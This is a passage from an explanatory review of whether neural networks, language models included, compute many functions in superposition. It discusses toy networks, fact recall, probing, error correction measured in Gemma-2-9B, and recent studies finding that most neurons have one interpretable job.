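The diagnostic uses inputs of 0 or 1, and the ReLU of such an input is the input itself. It therefore measures how well the first layer keeps the inputs apart, but not whether the network computes a nonlinear function of them.

### From single inputs to pairs

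At about the same time, Gibson described a second trained example in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (2026), a one-layer network that has to report which of its inputs are active, with the same output whatever their size. (A Bloom filter is a data structure that records each item by switching on several shared positions.) According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, this network also learned a binary code over its neurons, and nearly the same details remain unexplained in both cases. This similarity makes it less likely that the codewords are a quirk of the ReLU task.

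In both tasks, however, each output depends on only one input. Each AND in U-AND depends on two, so sharing a neuron serves a different purpose. In the sparse construction, a neuron fires only when two of its inputs are on, and the network uses this to compute their AND. In the L4 network, a single input is enough to switch a neuron on, and a second active input only causes interference. The L4 network also computes only two functions per neuron, far fewer than U-AND requires at scale.

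The L4 network's similarity to the sparse construction is that each input connects to a small, irregular set of neurons, which is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match "suggestive rather than exact". The L4 network differs in this from Newgas's U-AND networks, which were dense after training. The two experiments differ in task, loss function and ratio of neurons to inputs, so comparing them does not show which of these makes a trained code sparse. Training Newgas's U-AND network with L4 loss and no other changes would separate the effect of the loss from that of the task.

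## Whether language models compute this way

Evidence from language models is less direct than evidence from the networks discussed so far, because researchers chose the tasks for those networks but did not choose which functions a language model computes. The case for computation in superposition in language models begins with how much information they store.

### Recalling facts as computing ANDs

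Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on all three papers about the 50-neuron network, argues that most memorisation in language models is probably computation in superposition. His example is the word "Michael" in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 stores facts about Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and many other Michaels. Its activations seem to hold only about 30 to 100 features at a time, so it can't attach all these facts to the word "Michael" and has to look them up as needed. (The estimate comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions.) To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", GPT-2 needs to compute something like the AND of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". If the layers of neurons do this lookup, and GPT-2 stores more facts than it has neurons, then it computes more ANDs than it has neurons.

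Heimersheim invited objections, and a researcher who had studied how models recall facts agreed with him, calling the idea a key theme of that work. But Heimersheim describes the role of the neuron layers as folk wisdom, and he doesn't count the facts. The smallest GPT-2 has about 37,000 neurons, and it may well know more facts than that. His argument is weaker in its last step, which assumes that a network needs superposition to handle more combinations than it has neurons.

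Two researchers tested this idea on a small scale, with the names of eight famous athletes. Each input switches on one first name and one last name, and the network has to classify whether they belong to the same athlete, as in "Babe Ruth" but not "Peyton Ruth". The researchers first designed a solution with six neurons. Each neuron connects to the first and last names of four athletes and, as in the sparse construction, fires only when two of its inputs are on. Each athlete's names connect to three neurons. The network adds up the six activations, subtracts 2.5 and accepts the pair if the result is positive. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and scores 0.5, while "Peyton Ruth" activates two and scores −0.5. With this design, 12 neurons would be enough for 64 athletes.

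A trained network with six neurons used this mechanism only in part. A couple of its neurons worked as designed, but the others formed pairs that detected mismatched names. In effect, each first name had a number and the matching last name had its negative, such as +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. Matching names add up to zero, so neither neuron in the pair fires. Mismatched names give a positive or negative total, which activates one neuron or the other. Two neurons can therefore handle any number of athletes without superposition, as long as no two athletes share a name. Trained networks with only two neurons also found this solution, but reliably only with a favourable starting point or extra help during training.

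Counting facts and neurons is therefore not enough to establish superposition. But the cancelling trick is a poor model of fact recall. It shows whether a pair is valid but not who the person is, so a later layer could not use the result to find the right sport. It also fails when people share names. If the list contains Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and Barbara Jordan, the numbers for "Barbara Phelps" cancel too, even though she is not on the list. The two researchers suspect that networks need the shared-neuron mechanism when later layers depend on the person's identity, but they have not yet found an example.

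### Readable features and used features

Researchers can look for the combinations more directly with probes, which are readouts fitted to predict a property from a model's activations. In 2024, Sam Marks found that probes can read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. An XOR is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so this could look like evidence that models compute huge numbers of combinations.

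Hänni and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. A wide enough random layer makes every AND, and so every XOR, readable. The model may therefore contain readable XORs that it never learned to compute and never uses. They suggest the same may be true of directions that explain a high percentage of the variance in a concept, such as 80%.

A successful probe may not even show that later layers could use the feature. Probes usually test whether a threshold can separate a property's true cases from its false ones, which is a much weaker condition than ε-accuracy. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can both pass this test even when no further layer of neurons would make their AND separable, because the gap between the true and false cases can be arbitrarily small.

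For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature inside the network and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders don't avoid the problem, because on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones. To test Marks's XORs by intervention, one would change the activations along an XOR's direction, leave the two original features alone, and see whether the model behaves as if the XOR had flipped.

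### Errors across many layers

The constructions for a single layer also don't account for errors that accumulate across layers. Each layer of a language model works with the slightly inaccurate results of the layers before it. If every layer computes ANDs in superposition, these errors can grow exponentially with depth.

Hänni and colleagues deal with this by adding an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. Each feature should be 0 or 1, so a nonlinear layer can move values that are slightly off closer to whichever of the two is nearer. If the interference is at most about 1/√d, such a layer can reduce it by some power of log d. A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can use each pair to emulate one step of a logical circuit. The circuit can have up to about d^1.5 features at each step and a very large number of steps, and the emulation works on all but a negligible fraction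 of the sparse inputs.

The figure of d^1.5 depends on interference behaving like random noise. Lucius Bushnaq, a critic of the superposition idea whom the January 2024 post had largely won over, questioned this in the comments. The features' directions may be random, but training fixes them, so a given set of active features disturbs a given neuron the same way every time. If the features that a neuron uses happen to have overlapping directions, their errors add up instead of cancelling.

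A neuron can tolerate about d connected inputs if their errors partly cancel, but only about √d if the errors all have the same sign. For the sparse construction, same-sign errors would lower the limit on m from d^1.5 to d, so the layer could handle no more features than it has neurons.

Bushnaq also gave a reason to expect errors to have the same sign. ReLU outputs are never negative, so features computed by one ReLU layer tend to overlap positively when they reach the next. After discussing this with Mendel, he thought changing the biases would help, but ANDs with an input in common would probably still overlap. The later theorem doesn't fully resolve the objection, because it allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs, and the text a language model processes is not a random sample of all possible inputs.

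Some evidence suggests that the directions in trained language models are less favourable than random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* examines 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the neuron layers of a language model. Even with the best linear readout, their interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random directions. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model were within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess reflects something the model learned. This fits Bushnaq's concern that the overlaps are not random. But these results measure how well features can be stored and read, and an average excess of 20% is far from the worst case in the calculation above.

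### Testing for error correction

If language models correct errors, they should respond differently to real features than to interference. Interference is a mixture of small contributions from many features, so the model should suppress it while still responding to a change along any single feature's direction.

Earlier experiments had found that small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output until they reach a certain size. Hänni and colleagues regarded these plateaus as weak evidence for error correction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether that size depends on the direction of the change in the predicted way. They rotated each activation vector early in a model, usually at layer 2, towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then recorded the angle at which the effect on the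 second-to-last layer crossed a threshold.

Their main candidates for feature directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average difference in activations over at least 30 such pairs gives one direction. They made 33 directions this way, for concepts such as gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. Then they compared changes along each direction with changes along mixtures of two directions.

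If the two directions are scaled so that a change of size 1 along either one just reaches the threshold, a mixture with components a and b reaches it when |a|^p + |b|^p = 1, where p is an exponent fitted to the measurements. If p is 2, a mixture has the same effect as a change of the same overall size along either direction alone. If p is above 2, the model is less sensitive to mixtures, as error correction predicts. Superposition would require the model to favour more directions than it has dimensions, which is impossible for a response with p = 2.

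In Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, the results were:

| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
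| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The fifth row is the most demanding control, because its directions differ from those in the first row only in lacking a shared concept. Gradually rotating the matched-prompt directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2. For matched prompts, p was also above 2 in five other language models and with different layers, thresholds and ways of measuring the effect.

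The difference is consistent but small. With p at its median of 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% larger than a pure change to have the same effect. If the formula also holds for larger mixtures, which the experiment did not test, an even mixture of 100 directions would have to be about 35% larger. The true effect may be stronger, since the candidate directions are probably only approximations of real features. In a small network trained to remove noise, with 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

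Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus might instead arise because the model pushes unusual activations back towards their normal range, without treating individual features specially. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. And 33 directions are far fewer than the model's dimensions, so the experiment can't show that the model gives special treatment to more directions than it has dimensions. A model that removed noise from its stored features but gave each function its own neuron might also produce a p above 2. The result therefore supports one requirement of computation in superposition, but doesn't show that neurons share functions.

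### Neurons that seem to have one job

Research on individual neurons provides the main evidence that language models don't compute this way. If a model used the sparse construction, each neuron would respond to combinations from a random set of inputs, so its activity would be hard to interpret on its own. The dense circuit would be even harder to interpret, because every neuron would respond to every input.

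In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that real neurons are not like this. He helped find the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks this interpretation was wrong, because no later part of the model uses that combination of neurons. He also retrained improved versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than taking on unrelated jobs.

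Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. About 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to combine unrelated things turn out to have first detected one thing and then others connected to it. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

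In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some groups of its neurons for any given word. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but some had several unrelated roles. Written descriptions of the neurons made it possible to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do.

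Shone and Dunlap (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In the sparse construction, by contrast, every neuron that fires contributes to the readoffs of thousands of pairs.

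### What the neuron findings rule out

Together, these studies are good evidence against the idea that language models mostly use arbitrary wiring like that of the sparse construction or the dense circuit. They are much weaker evidence against shared neurons in general, because a neuron can have one recognisable role and still contribute to many functions.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single, easily described output but helps to recall two unrelated facts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Recall is therefore spread across neurons, as computation in superposition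 would predict, but the neurons are not an arbitrary selection.

The athlete network shows how the two can coexist. Its designers assigned four athletes to each neuron arbitrarily, so a neuron's activity has no simple meaning. If the groups had been meaningful, such as baseball players or women, each neuron would seem to have one clear job. The network could still recognise more athletes than it had neurons, as long as no two athletes belonged to exactly the same groups. A language model could recall facts similarly, using combinations of neurons that are each easy to understand. Heimersheim's argument requires only that neurons be shared in this way.

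The sparsity results don't settle whether language models compute this way either. In the 50-neuron network trained with L4 loss, a single active input switches on only five to seven neurons, yet every neuron serves several inputs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A small rise in average loss also doesn't show that the weak activations are unimportant for facts. Most facts matter for very few words, so a model could lose many rare ones with little effect on the average. Testing a model on rare facts after removing its weak activations would show whether those activations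 help to store them.
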